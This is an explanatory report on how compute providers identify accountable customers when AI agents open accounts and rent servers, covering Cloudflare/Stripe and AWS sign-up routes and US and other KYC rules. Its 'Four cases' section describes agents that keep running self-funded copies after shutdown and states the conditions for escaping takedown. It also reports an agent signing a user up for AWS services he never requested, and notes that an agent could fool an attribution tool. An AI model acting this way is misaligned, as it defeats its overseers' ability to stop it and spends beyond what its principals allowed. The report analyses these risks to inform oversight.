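# Identifying the accountable customer when AI agents buy compute on their own

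## Customers, principals and AI agents

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the procedures a business uses to identify its customers and monitor them afterwards. Banks developed them, and governments and researchers have since proposed them for compute providers, the companies that rent out processing power over the internet. These providers range from Amazon's cloud division to small firms with a few racks of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. All such checks rest on the assumption that a person or company holds the account. That assumption is weaker now that AI agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal) can open accounts with some providers, pay, and start servers. An agent usually acts for somebody, but the provider may not know who that is or what they allowed, and sometimes there may be nobody.

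### What a provider sells and what it learns about the buyer

Suppose a six-person company sells transcription software to veterinary clinics and wants to retrain its speech model on the names of animal medicines. The job needs a powerful GPU for only two days, so the company rents a server that contains one instead of buying the chip. This is called infrastructure as a service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed US Commerce Department rule for cloud companies, describes it as running software and storing data on rented servers without the cost of maintaining them.

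The rental has four parts. The account is the provider's record of the customer. The payment method, usually a card, lets the provider charge for use. The access credential, often a string of characters called an API token, is a secret that a program sends with each request to show that it may act on the account. The server is the machine, or part of one, that the customer starts with such a request and deletes when the work ends. Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts websites and software, says a coding agent needs an account, a way to pay and a token before it can put an application online. Until recently, a human obtained all three. The token matters most here because the provider starts a server for anyone who presents a valid one, and can't tell from the request whether a person or a program wrote it.

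To open an account at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the buyer enters an email address and a password, marks the account as personal or business, gives contact details, accepts the customer agreement, adds a payment method with a billing address, and types in a code sent by phone. Activation usually takes minutes. AWS treats the phone code as identity verification, but it shows only that the buyer can receive a message at that number.

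Cloud companies and others who commented on the Commerce Department's plans said that providers do not all collect the same customer data, though an email address and a payment method are normal. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how compute providers could help regulate AI, gives a longer list drawn from the privacy policies of large and small providers. It includes names, phone numbers, identity documents, bank details and tax numbers, as well as data that buyers reveal unintentionally, such as IP addresses, time zone, device type and language. Customers can fake much of this, but they can hardly fake the billing data, which show what hardware they rented and for how many hours. So a provider tends to know precisely how much computing an account used and only roughly who used it. It mostly cannot see what the software did, since providers by design do not inspect customers'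 code and data.

### Know-your-customer checks

Know-your-customer (KYC) procedures test the claims a customer makes on a sign-up form. They have four steps: identifying the customer, verifying the identity, screening it against lists, and monitoring the account. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) applies this banking procedure to compute. Its scheme is meant for customers who train the largest AI models, and two days on one GPU would fall far below its threshold, but the steps work the same way for purchases of any size.

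To identify itself, the transcription company would have to give the provider its registered name, proof of incorporation, office address, directors and tax number. It would also have to provide the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who ultimately owns or controls the company. The provider verifies these details against an independent source, such as a government company register. It then checks the names against lists such as the US Entity List, which covers organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. The provider monitors the account for as long as it is open. For example, it ought to ask for an explanation if a six-person firm that said it was retraining a speech model ordered two thousand GPUs.

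US banking rules, enforced by the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, divide the procedure slightly differently. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four duties: verify customers, verify the beneficial owners of companies, understand the purpose of the customer relationship, and watch for suspicious transactions while keeping customer details up to date. The duty to understand the purpose carries over well to compute, because a provider can recognize an order for two thousand GPUs as odd only if it knows what the customer said it was doing.

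Identifying the customer is a deterrent, since people are slower to run a fraud from an account in their own name. It also lets the provider turn a buyer away or cut one off later. Egan and Heim point out that renting out compute gives more control than exporting chips, because a provider can switch off a server at any time, while nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country.

KYC also helps investigators trace an attack. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack, and quickly move to replacements. It blames short-lived registrations and foreign resellers who may not record who their buyers are. Liability depends on the same records because, as *Governing Through the Cloud* argues, a court or regulator needs to know who ran what before it can decide who pays for an incident.

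Customer checks have a mixed record in banking. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then caused reporting to rise sharply, but it also led more customers to evade the rules, some by splitting large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. The checks also burden honest customers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, lists expense, barriers to access and loss of privacy among the drawbacks of applying such checks to AI.

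When KYC succeeds, the provider has an accountable customer, meaning a person or company that it can name, contact and hold responsible for the account. Sometimes a provider can do only some of these things. A throwaway email address lets it contact a customer it cannot name. A shell company can have a genuine registration and a director who answers letters, but own nothing that a court could seize.

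### Agents and the people they act for

Now suppose the transcription company has a coding agent handle the rental. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, defines an agent as a large language model paired with tools, which are functions that fetch information or have an effect in the world, such as sending a bank transfer. A surrounding program gives the model the task and the results so far, the model picks the next tool to call, and this repeats until the model indicates that the task is done. The company's agent would read the training script, call one tool to list prices and another to start a server, copy the script to the server and check on the results.

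An AI agent differs from a chatbot in that its steps have consequences and no human approves each one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, covers only systems that can make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user. It includes coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code because an agent that can write and run code can do most other things on a computer.

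The example is ordinary. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly listed agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of them, and the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65%. In a press release carried by The Green Sheet, the GPU marketplace io.net says its service lets an agent make the kind of purchase in the example: the agent can find the best-priced GPU, rent it and release it when the job ends.

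An agent's principal is the person or company for whom it acts. The word comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it to the user of an AI agent, who delegates authority to the agent and sets its goals and limits in a prompt. According to Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a human principal normally funds the agent, supplies its computing power, sets its objective and answers for the consequences. The transcription company does all four.

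Engineers use "principal" more loosely. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lets the principal be a human, a piece of software or another agent, and agents can pass subtasks down a chain. Anyone trying to identify who is responsible has to follow that chain up to a person or a company. Qu, Zhao and colleagues note in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) that legal systems do not recognise AI software as a legal actor and typically place liability on its developers, deployers or operators.

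The principal and the accountable customer are usually the same party. But if an agent working for a company signs up with an employee's personal card, the provider's records list the employee.

### Four cases

An agent's purchase can relate to a principal in four ways, and the provider may receive the same email address, card details and phone code in all four.

In case A, the agent acts within its authority for an identified principal. The transcription company tells its agent to rent one server with one GPU, spend no more than $150 and delete the server when training ends, and the agent does so. If the server starts sending spam, the provider writes to the company, just as it would if an employee had rented it. This is an authorised agent. People might also call it "sanctioned", but that could be confusing because in trade law the word describes parties or places under economic penalties.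 *Governing Through the Cloud* uses it in this sense when it discusses keeping compute from buyers in "sanctioned geographical areas".

In case B, the principal is just as easy to find, but the agent exceeds its authority. For example, it might rent twenty servers because twenty finish sooner, or leave the one server running for a month. The cause could be a vague instruction, a plain error, or text that an attacker planted on a web page to mislead the agent. Under Cloudflare's arrangement with the payments company Stripe, an agent can by default spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. Such a cap limits the bill but not what the agent does with the servers it can afford. KYC gives the provider the right name but no record of what the company permitted, so the provider cannot tell this purchase from an authorised one.

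In case C, the principal hides or uses a false identity. The transcription company is a shell that a hacking group set up after losing its accounts elsewhere, and the agent follows the group's instructions exactly. It is still not an authorised agent, because that requires an identifiable principal. This problem is much older than AI. Egan and Heim describe FinCEN's long trouble with shell companies, and some who commented on the Commerce Department's plans doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers at all. Banks scrutinise risky customers more closely, sometimes commissioning intelligence reports on a company's owners, but nobody will do that for a $150 rental.

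In case D, no one directs the agent. This can happen by accident if the company orders its agent shut down but a copy is already running on another server, which it pays for by doing freelance programming. It can also be deliberate, as when one of the founders gives a copy its own cryptocurrency wallet, tells it to support itself and throws away the means of controlling it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises both routes, noting that humans could cause a loss of control by choosing to release highly capable agents.

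Hu and Fangting add abandonment, where the owner dies or loses the keys. Their paper is speculative design about agents that run on blockchains, not a report of events. They observe that when the principal disappears, payments continue and nothing visible changes, which is also true of ordinary cloud accounts. A provider that checked the transcription company only when the account opened might not know that the firm dissolved a year ago, even if its records were accurate at the time.

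The line between cases C and D depends on whether anyone still controls the agents. Qu and colleagues describe several ways in which a developer might release self-funding agents. In one, all the copies share a wallet with the developer, who collects the proceeds and can hinder the agents by withdrawing the money. That developer is a principal, and the agents belong in case C if he conceals himself. The agents belong in case D if each copy keeps its own wallet and the developer retains neither control nor income. The two cases may be very hard to tell apart from outside.

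Case D matters because the last resort against a misbehaving AI system is to switch it off, and a system that can pay for servers could keep running copies of itself after its developer wants it stopped. According to Qu and colleagues, this requires that the agent's expected income at least cover its running costs and that new copies start faster than others can take them down. An agent that meets only the income condition still depends on its host, and shutting down that one server stops it, however much money it has. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the same objection to companies that claim a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Some designers would like to remove this dependence, and *The Agent Economy* (2026) treats agents that pay for their own compute, without a human sponsor, as a design goal. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is to end in a lasting loss of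 control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But an agent without its own hardware has to get it from somebody, which is why Egan and Heim, in a 2023 footnote, already wanted providers to make sure that whoever obtains compute is a legitimate legal entity and not a rogue AI system acting alone.

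## How an agent opens an account and rents a server

An agent can rent a server in three ways that start with a human's account. A platform where the user is already signed in can vouch for that user to a new provider, which then opens an account. The user can sign up with the provider directly and connect the agent afterwards. The agent can also use credentials that a company already holds. In each case the provider gets some information about a human, but who collected it and how well they checked it vary a lot. The provider usually learns much less about the agent.

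### Signing up through Stripe

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and Stripe launched a protocol that lets an agent open a Cloudflare account, pay for services and put software online. It works for anyone signed in to Stripe and runs inside Stripe Projects, which was still in open beta according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026).

A person at the transcription company first installs Stripe's command-line tool (a program that takes typed commands), logs in to Stripe, starts a project and tells the agent what to build. The agent can then do most of the work, in three stages that Cloudflare calls discovery, authorisation and payment.

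In discovery, the agent runs a command that returns a catalogue of services from Cloudflare and other companies. Stripe's page for the product also features the database company Neon, the analytics company PostHog and the video company HeyGen. Cloudflare concedes that the list could overwhelm a person, but an agent can read all of it and choose according to the task and the user's preferences. The user doesn't need to know what any provider sells, so an agent could make a founder of the transcription company the customer of a firm she had never heard of.

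During authorisation, Stripe acts as the identity provider, telling Cloudflare who the signed-in user is, and Cloudflare trusts that information. Cloudflare then checks whether the user's email address already has an account. If it does, the user has to approve the agent's access on a consent screen that follows OAuth, a common standard for letting one program use your account with another company without giving it your password. Otherwise, Cloudflare creates an account immediately, with no sign-up page or consent screen. It sends the credentials back to Stripe's tool, which stores them and lets the agent use them.

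Stripe includes a payment token in its request to Cloudflare, and Cloudflare uses the token to bill the user. The agent never receives the card number. If the user has no card on file with Stripe, the agent asks for one.

The default limit of $100 a month per provider would stop the transcription company's agent from completing a $150 job with a single provider, but an agent using five providers could spend $500 a month without anyone raising the limit. Users can raise it, and Cloudflare suggests that those who do set budget alerts.

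Cloudflare says that a human must accept its terms of service and that no other human step is required. It also says humans "can be in the loop" to grant permission, which leaves that choice to the user. Its announcement doesn't describe any way to check that a person, rather than the agent, accepted the terms. An agent that can operate a browser or a command line can usually accept them too, so for now the requirement is better understood as a rule that binds the user than as a technical barrier.

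Cloudflare does not list the details Stripe sends about the user, but they must include an email address, since Cloudflare uses it to look for an existing account. Its announcement mentions no identity document and no field for the agent's name, developer or instructions. Stripe may know much more about the user than it passes on. Whether a provider may legally rely on Stripe's check is a separate question.

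When an agent opens a Cloudflare account, the account is in the user's name and the bill goes to the user's card. A teaser on Cloudflare's blog said that agents could now "be Cloudflare customers", but the full announcement more accurately describes them as acting on behalf of their users.

Stripe acts as an orchestrator, a platform that vouches for a signed-in user so that the user's agent can open accounts elsewhere. Cloudflare says that any platform with signed-in users can do the same. For example, a company that makes a coding agent could send Cloudflare one request, and Cloudflare would create an account for the user and return a token for that account. Cloudflare also vouches for its own customers when they want a database from PlanetScale, and bills them through the payment method it already has.

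The quality of the identity data therefore depends on the orchestrator. A payments company has strong reasons to know who its users are. A new coding tool might ask only for an email address, and could then vouch for nothing else. Cloudflare asks interested platforms to get in touch, so it can presumably turn some away, but its announcement sets no minimum identity check for orchestrators. Cloudflare and Stripe planned to publish a fuller specification, which would be the natural place for one.

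In Cloudflare's demonstration, the agent built a website, put it online and bought a domain name, which is a more modest purchase than renting a powerful GPU. But the protocol doesn't depend on what the provider sells, so a GPU host that joined the catalogue could take orders in the same way.

### AWS's new sign-up

AWS has been introducing a second way to open an account, alongside the older one that uses a phone code. The user chooses "Sign up" on AWS's website and logs in with an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon account. They then enter a name and the code AWS emails to the address behind that login, choose a password and fill in contact details. AWS lists no phone code among these steps.

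AWS may also ask for payment information, in which case it places a one-dollar hold on the card for three to five days to verify the account and deter fraud. New customers normally start on a free plan and pay nothing until they upgrade. Those AWS considers ineligible for the free plan have to provide payment details and start on the paid plan.

These checks establish fairly little. The login shows that the buyer controls a Google or GitHub account, the code shows that they can read mail sent to an address, and the hold shows that a card works. The name and contact details are whatever the buyer types. If someone logs in through Apple and uses its "Hide My Email" feature, AWS receives an alias instead of their email address. AWS can still write to that customer, but it would have to go through Apple to learn the real address.

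After sign-up, AWS creates a project, which contains an account and the settings for sharing it with colleagues. On the paid plan, the owner can set an optional monthly spend limit for each project. This limit is only available to people who use the new sign-up.

According to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*, these customers can't choose where AWS runs their servers, buy from its marketplace or use its full range of services. AWS directs anyone who needs fine-grained control over permissions to the older sign-up. By default, any code in a new-style project can reach everything else in that project. A buyer therefore has to choose at first between a cap on what the agent spends and detailed control over what it may do, although AWS lets customers activate missing features later.

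No agent is involved until the owner connects one to the project. To do this, the owner opens the project's settings, copies a prompt that AWS has written and gives it to a coding agent, which runs a setup script. The agent then has credentials for that project. According to AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool*, they are valid for 12 hours. For 90 days, a command can renew them by opening a browser window, where the user doesn't have to do anything. After that, a human has to grant access again.

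The 90-day rule is one of the few features of these routes that bear on abandoned agents. If the transcription company dissolved and nobody was left to approve the next renewal, its agent would lose this access within about three months. The safeguard is imperfect, because the expiry would not stop servers the agent had already started. The agent might also have created other credentials in the meantime, since AWS allows additional users and roles inside a project. The Cloudflare announcement describes no comparable deadline, so an agent on that route could perhaps continue for as long as the stored token and the card remained valid.

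AWS tells users that they are responsible for whatever their coding agent does in a project, including any charges. The accountable customer is the person who signed up, even if they had little to do with a particular purchase.

It is unclear how many people can use any of this. As of September 2026, AWS was releasing the new sign-up to "a limited number of customers", according to its documentation.

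### Letting the agent do the signing up

In November 2026 Rohini Gaonkar, a developer advocate at AWS, published a post called "I Let Claude Code Create My AWS Account". The engineer and blogger Ganglani (2026) recounts how it went in *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* and is much less happy about it than Gaonkar was.

The agent reached AWS through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets language models call outside tools. AWS runs an MCP server that offers its tools to agents. An agent can connect to this server and search the documentation before it has an account, because AWS requires credentials only for tools that run commands and scripts.

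Ganglani describes a process that begins when the user asks Claude Code to set up AWS. The agent calls the server's sign-up tool to start the new sign-up process. AWS creates a project with its standard settings, and its command-line tool gives the agent temporary credentials. The agent then starts setting up what the user wanted. Nobody creates a root user, the login with full control of an ordinary AWS account, or copies a permanent key by hand. Ganglani counts one human approval in the process.

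He considers the absence of permanent keys a real improvement, since people leak them all the time. But he asks, "Who approved the spend authority?" and objects that the agent faces no further human checkpoint unless the user has built one.

His list of steps leaves out the login and the emailed code, which AWS's instructions require. The user may still do both in a browser while the agent waits, which would give AWS the same evidence about the human as an ordinary sign-up. But an agent might be able to do them too. AWS says that if someone is already signed in to Google in their browser, the sign-up uses that account. An agent that controlled the browser and could read the user's mail would have what it needs for both steps. AWS would then hold the same name and confirmed address, with no evidence that their owner knew about the account.

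The sources also differ on payment. Ganglani writes that a new account needs no card until the user upgrades to the paid plan, while AWS says it might request payment information at sign-up. Both can be true if AWS asks only some people. The free plan includes a $100 credit, lets users earn up to $100 more, and ends when the credits run out or after six months. If AWS didn't ask for a card, an agent could use up to $200 in services before anyone entered a card number. The upgrade is irreversible and covers every project the user owns, so the optional spend limits matter most from then on.

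Ganglani's main worry for companies is that such an account begins outside the AWS organisation, which a firm uses to control all its accounts together. If an engineer at the transcription company lets an agent open one, the founders may not find out, and AWS's records will name only the engineer.

An agent can also sign up for things that nobody asked for. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested. This is an example of case B.

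Gaonkar's post shows that agent-run sign-up works, but she works for AWS, which was still limiting the new sign-up two months earlier. It may not yet be possible for every agent to open an AWS account for every user.

### Using credentials that a company already holds

The third route is to use an existing account, which requires no sign-up. The transcription company may have opened its AWS account years ago, and AWS already has its name, address and record of paid bills. The agent needs only a credential that works on that account.

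Often an employee chooses which credentials an agent uses. AWS explains on its security blog that developers name these credentials in a settings file when they connect an agent to AWS. Many pick their own administrator credentials, a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) that the whole team shares, or even a role meant for live systems. AWS is concerned that companies give employees broad permissions because they trust their judgment, and that an agent then gets the same permissions and works much faster, without that judgment.

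Sometimes an agent uses a person's credentials without anyone having decided to give it access. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer who was doing design work with an agent on a company laptop. When the agent needed details about the firm's AWS setup, it used the engineer's credentials because he was already signed in. The story comes from an early customer of HYPR, which sells a product for this problem, but it is plausible, since a program running on a laptop can generally use whatever the user is logged in to.

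On this route, no human has to approve each purchase. Somebody accepted AWS's terms when the account was opened, and the developer gave the agent its access, perhaps without thinking about servers. The developer may not even need to be present to grant that access. *OAuth support for the AWS MCP*, a repost of an AWS notice, describes a way to authorise agents from a program, without a browser. Accounts opened through the older sign-up can't use AWS's new spend limits, so the company has to rely on its own budgets.

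AWS can't always tell an agent using an engineer's credentials from the engineer, but it has begun to separate the two. Its MCP server gives agents a tool that runs short scripts and covers more than 15,000 AWS operations, including those that start servers. AWS labels requests made through the MCP server so that a company can distinguish an agent's actions from a human's. The company could then, for example, let its engineers delete a database but forbid their agents to. RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), featuring an AWS product manager, describes the tool and the labels. An agent that runs ordinary commands in the engineer's terminal avoids the labels because it doesn't go through the MCP server.

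*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a demonstration tool that tries to cover such agents too. When Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the coding agent Amp launches another program, it leaves a session number in that program's environment variables, which are settings that any program can read. Whenever somebody on the laptop asks for AWS credentials, the tool looks for these session numbers and reports what it finds to the company's login service, which passes the information on to AWS.

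An agent could replace the tool with one that reports false information. Steele guards against this with App Attest, a feature Apple added to macOS in 2026 that lets a server confirm that a message came from an unaltered copy of a particular application. The laptop also keeps the tool's secret key in a protected chip, where other programs can't use it.

The result is an entry in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. Steele's sample entry lists the user ("aidan"), the agent ("amp"), the agent's session and the laptop's serial number. It also records that the agent was identified from environment variables ("env"). If twenty servers appeared overnight, the transcription company could use such an entry to find which engineer's laptop and which agent session the request came from.

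Steele acknowledges that the tool can be fooled. Apple's feature proves that the tool is genuine, but a malicious agent could launch it with a clean set of variables and pass for a human. He calls the detection "best-effort" and intends it for tidier operations, not security. He also says that AI wrote all the code and that he hasn't reviewed it closely. His demonstration is best taken as evidence that AWS's log can now hold this information when a company supplies it.

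AWS wants to go further and give each agent its own identity. At its annual conference on 1 December 2026, it previewed IAM for agents, a service named after "identity and access management", its system for controlling who may do what in an account. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, which draws on the news site IT Pro's coverage of the keynote, reports that every agent will get a verifiable identity with separate credentials, as will every sub-agent to which it hands part of a task. AWS says the principle is to give an agent "no more access than the person it's working for".

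If it works as described, an agent would no longer need to pose as the engineer, and a company could cut off one agent without locking out an employee. But the principle only sets an upper limit. If an engineer may rent twenty servers, her agent could still be allowed to rent twenty, whatever she asked it to do. KBY Technologies points out that an agent with a broad role can do everything that role allows, however its identity is labelled. AWS had given no release date, and neither its briefing nor IT Pro's coverage explained how the identities would work or fit with existing roles.

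AWS announced a spending control on the same day. Amazon Bedrock Gateway lets a company set a dollar limit for a user, a group or a role and, unlike a budget alert, blocks further requests once the limit is reached. The limit covers what agents spend on AI models through AWS, but not the servers they rent. Only selected customers could try it.

Each of the products ties an agent more closely to a company that already has an account, so the agent is not an independent customer. The news site SiliconANGLE nevertheless referred to AWS's "growing autonomous customers" in the headline of its conference report (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*).

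### What each route records

The table compares the records each route leaves with the provider. "Checked" means somebody tested the information in some way, and "stated" means a person simply supplied it.

| | Through Stripe | AWS's new sign-up | AWS sign-up run by an agent | A company's existing account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who opens the account** | Cloudflare, automatically, at the agent's request | The user, in a browser | The agent, through AWS's sign-up tool | The company, at some earlier date |
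| **Checked about the human** | A Stripe login | A Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login; an emailed code; sometimes a card | Probably the same, but it is unclear who completes the steps | The employee's login, which the company checks |
| **Stated by the human** | Whatever Stripe collected and passes on | Name and contact details | Probably the same | The company's details from its original sign-up |
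| **Recorded about the agent** | Nothing that Cloudflare describes | Nothing at sign-up; later, a label on requests through AWS's MCP server | That label, once the agent has credentials | That label; with extra software, the agent's name and session |
| **Where a human must consent** | Accepting the terms; granting access to an existing account | Signing up; granting the agent access again after 90 days | One prompt; the rest is unclear | Nowhere, for a single purchase |
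| **Spending cap** | $100 a month per provider unless the user raises it | No charges on the free plan; optional limit on the paid plan | The same | Only the company's own budgets |
| **Availability** | Open beta | A limited number of customers in September 2026 | An AWS employee demonstrated it in November 2026 | In use; per-agent identities in preview |

The checks mostly cover mailboxes, logins and cards. They let a provider contact the customer and usually charge them, which is part of making a customer accountable, but they don't establish a legal name. Neither Cloudflare nor AWS mentions checking the name against an identity document or a company register when describing these sign-ups. A hacking group with a working card and a new Google account could complete AWS's listed steps as easily as the transcription company, unless AWS's fraud checks caught it.

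Of the four, an established company account gives the strongest evidence of who is behind the agent. AWS has dealt with the firm for years and may have a signed contract with it. But AWS relies on the company to identify the individual employee. The "aidan" in Steele's log is a user name supplied by the login service, and AWS cannot independently check whether a person called Aidan exists.

Information about the agent is weaker on every route. AWS can confirm that a request passed through its MCP server, but the agent's name and session number come from the agent's own software, and anyone who controls that software can change them. An agent that avoids the labelled path looks like a person, so a missing label doesn't rule out an agent.

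None of the four keeps a record of what the human told the agent to do. A spend limit records only how much money the agent may spend. The session number in Steele's log comes closest to recording the rest, because the employer can use it to find the conversation in which the engineer set the task and check whether anybody asked for twenty servers, but AWS has only the number.

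## What the law requires compute providers to know

No U.S. law yet requires a cloud company to learn the legal name of a customer who rents one GPU. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024, for foreign customers only, but has not finalized it. An export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers, but it restricts only rentals that reach dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. Economic sanctions apply to every rental but don't specify what the provider must ask. India and China already require cloud companies to identify their customers.

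| Rule | What triggers it | What the provider must know | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US customer identification proposal** | A foreign customer or foreign owner | Name, address, owners, payment source, contact details, IP addresses | Proposed in January 2024, not final |
| **US export rule on remote access** | A large amount of advanced computing power for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries | Headquarters, ultimate parent, ownership and control | In force since 19 November 2026 |
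| **US economic sanctions** | Any dealing with a listed party or an embargoed place | Enough to avoid such dealings | In force |
| **Remote Access Security Act** | A foreign person using controlled technology over a network | Depends on later regulations | Passed the House, pending in the Senate |
| **India's CERT-In directions** | Any customer of a data center or cloud company | Validated name and contact details, purpose, ownership | In force since 2022 |
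| **China's real-name rules** | Any cloud customer | Real identity | In force |

### The customer identification rule proposed in 2024

Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme, the policy background to the American proposal, was partly meant to close a gap in export controls. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent one. Egan and Heim wanted government and industry to agree on a threshold of computing power that would change with the technology and not affect most developers. Above that threshold, providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. They also wanted other countries to adopt similar schemes, since customers could otherwise take their business abroad.

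The Commerce Department's proposal combines requirements from two executive orders. In January 2021, Executive Order 13984 told the department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers. Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, added reports on foreigners who train large AI models. The identity check matters more for agents because it would apply to purchases of any size, from a five-dollar server to a training run costing millions.

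*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), available in full in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, defines a customer as an individual or entity that contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account. An individual is a natural person, and an entity is a corporation, partnership, trust or other organisation. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US person. A US person is a citizen, a permanent resident, an organisation formed under American law, or anyone located in the United States. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25% of it.

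Suppose the transcription company is based in Toronto and rents its GPU from an American provider. Before opening the account, the provider would have to obtain:

- the company's name, including any other names it trades under
- its principal place of business, the country or province under whose law it exists, and the places from which it will use the server
- the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, a transaction identifier or a cryptocurrency wallet address
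- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses that anyone uses to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each occasion.

Each foreign beneficial owner would have to supply the same kind of information. No more than four people can hold 25% each, so the paperwork for a six-person firm would be modest. It would still be far more than Cloudflare or AWS describes collecting at sign-up, where neither company asks who owns the customer. Some of the information would be easy to add. For example, the payment token that Stripe sends Cloudflare might well count, because the proposal accepts equivalent information from a payment processor.

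If the company were in Ohio and all its owners were US persons, the provider would only have to establish that, and the rest of the rule would not apply. A Canadian founder with a 30% stake would bring the company under the rule if she lived in Toronto, but not if she lived in Ohio. The provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone claiming to be American. Commerce asked the public whether the data would be enough to distinguish foreign customers from others, a reasonable question because a buyer, or a buyer's agent, can enter any address.

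After collecting the data, the provider would have to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. It could check documents, use other methods, or combine the two, as long as it wrote down its procedure. Its written programme would have to state when a failed check leads it to refuse an account, allow restricted or closely monitored use, or close the account. The provider would also have to recheck customers' details periodically and require customers to report new beneficial owners. It would have to keep records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

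The proposed rule would also cover free trials, so AWS's free plan would not be exempt just because the customer had not paid. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that proposed the rule, also intended it to cover services that speed up or relay web traffic, but not domain name registration. The rule would therefore not cover the domain that Cloudflare's agent bought in its demonstration, but it would probably cover the hosting.

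The proposal gives resellers special attention because they can hide the end user. An American reseller would count as a provider and need its own identification programme, though it could adopt its supplier's by agreement. A foreign reseller would also need a programme, and its American supplier would be responsible for it. The supplier would have to certify the programme every year and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If the supplier knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. These duties seem not to apply to an orchestrator such as Stripe when it only passes a user to Cloudflare, because the user holds the resulting account. The proposal has no clause on whether a provider may rely on the orchestrator's identity check, although bank identification rules do cover this kind of reliance.

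An American provider would have to report a training run when a foreign person uses its services to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The provider would have 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of computing operations, the planned dates and the type of chip. The report would also describe how the customer protects the trained model from theft, including any relevant security breaches in the previous four years. Commerce left the technical threshold to later rules, but Executive Order 14110 had set an interim figure of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 running at full speed for two days, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, so the transcription company's job would be more than half a million times too small to reach that figure.

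A provider could avoid the identification duties by setting up an approved programme to deter abuse. It would look for and respond to warning signs, such as suspicious identity data or unusual account activity, instead of establishing who every foreign customer is. It would still have to report large training runs. This option may suit agent customers better than identity checks do, because an agent that starts renting servers at an unusual pace produces a warning sign even if its principal's identity documents are valid. But the provider might know very little about who the principal was.

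A violation would carry a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation would carry up to 20 years in prison.

None of this binds anyone yet. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the last step listed in Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* entry for the rule is Commerce processing the responses. Commerce appears to have neither issued a final rule nor formally withdrawn the proposal. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports and much of the basis for the duties on foreign resellers. The identity check rests mainly on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed at the end of his first term. Commerce could still finish that part, but nearly three years of inaction suggest it is not a priority.

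### Objections about burden, privacy and lost business

The Commerce Department asked for comments on the identity check in September 2021, before it added the AI provisions, and responded to the 21 it received in its 2024 proposal. Most respondents expected the rule to burden providers and worried that compliance would be expensive. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department addressed these concerns by letting each provider design a programme to suit its size, services and risks. The department also dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, which it judged too burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

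That concession makes the rule easier to follow, but also easier to evade with false information. A customer can easily copy a real company's name and address, and the proposal doesn't specify which documents or databases a provider must check them against. A provider could comply by examining passports or by running only a quick database search.

Respondents wanted any processing of customer data to comply with European and Californian privacy law. Commerce replied that it had tried to ensure this, saying that the laws either do not protect the information in question or exempt its collection. The proposed safeguards are more concrete than that assurance. Providers would have to limit access to employees who need the records and protect the records with measures such as encryption. Many respondents, however, asked for rules that would help the police get domain registration data, which had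 become harder to obtain since the European law took effect.

A separate power in the proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce ban or restrict accounts for particular foreigners or for people in particular countries. Some respondents predicted that the threat alone would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. Commerce said it had tried to keep costs down, and under AGORA's text the Secretary would have to consider whether a measure put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. Each measure would lapse after a year unless the Secretary renewed it.

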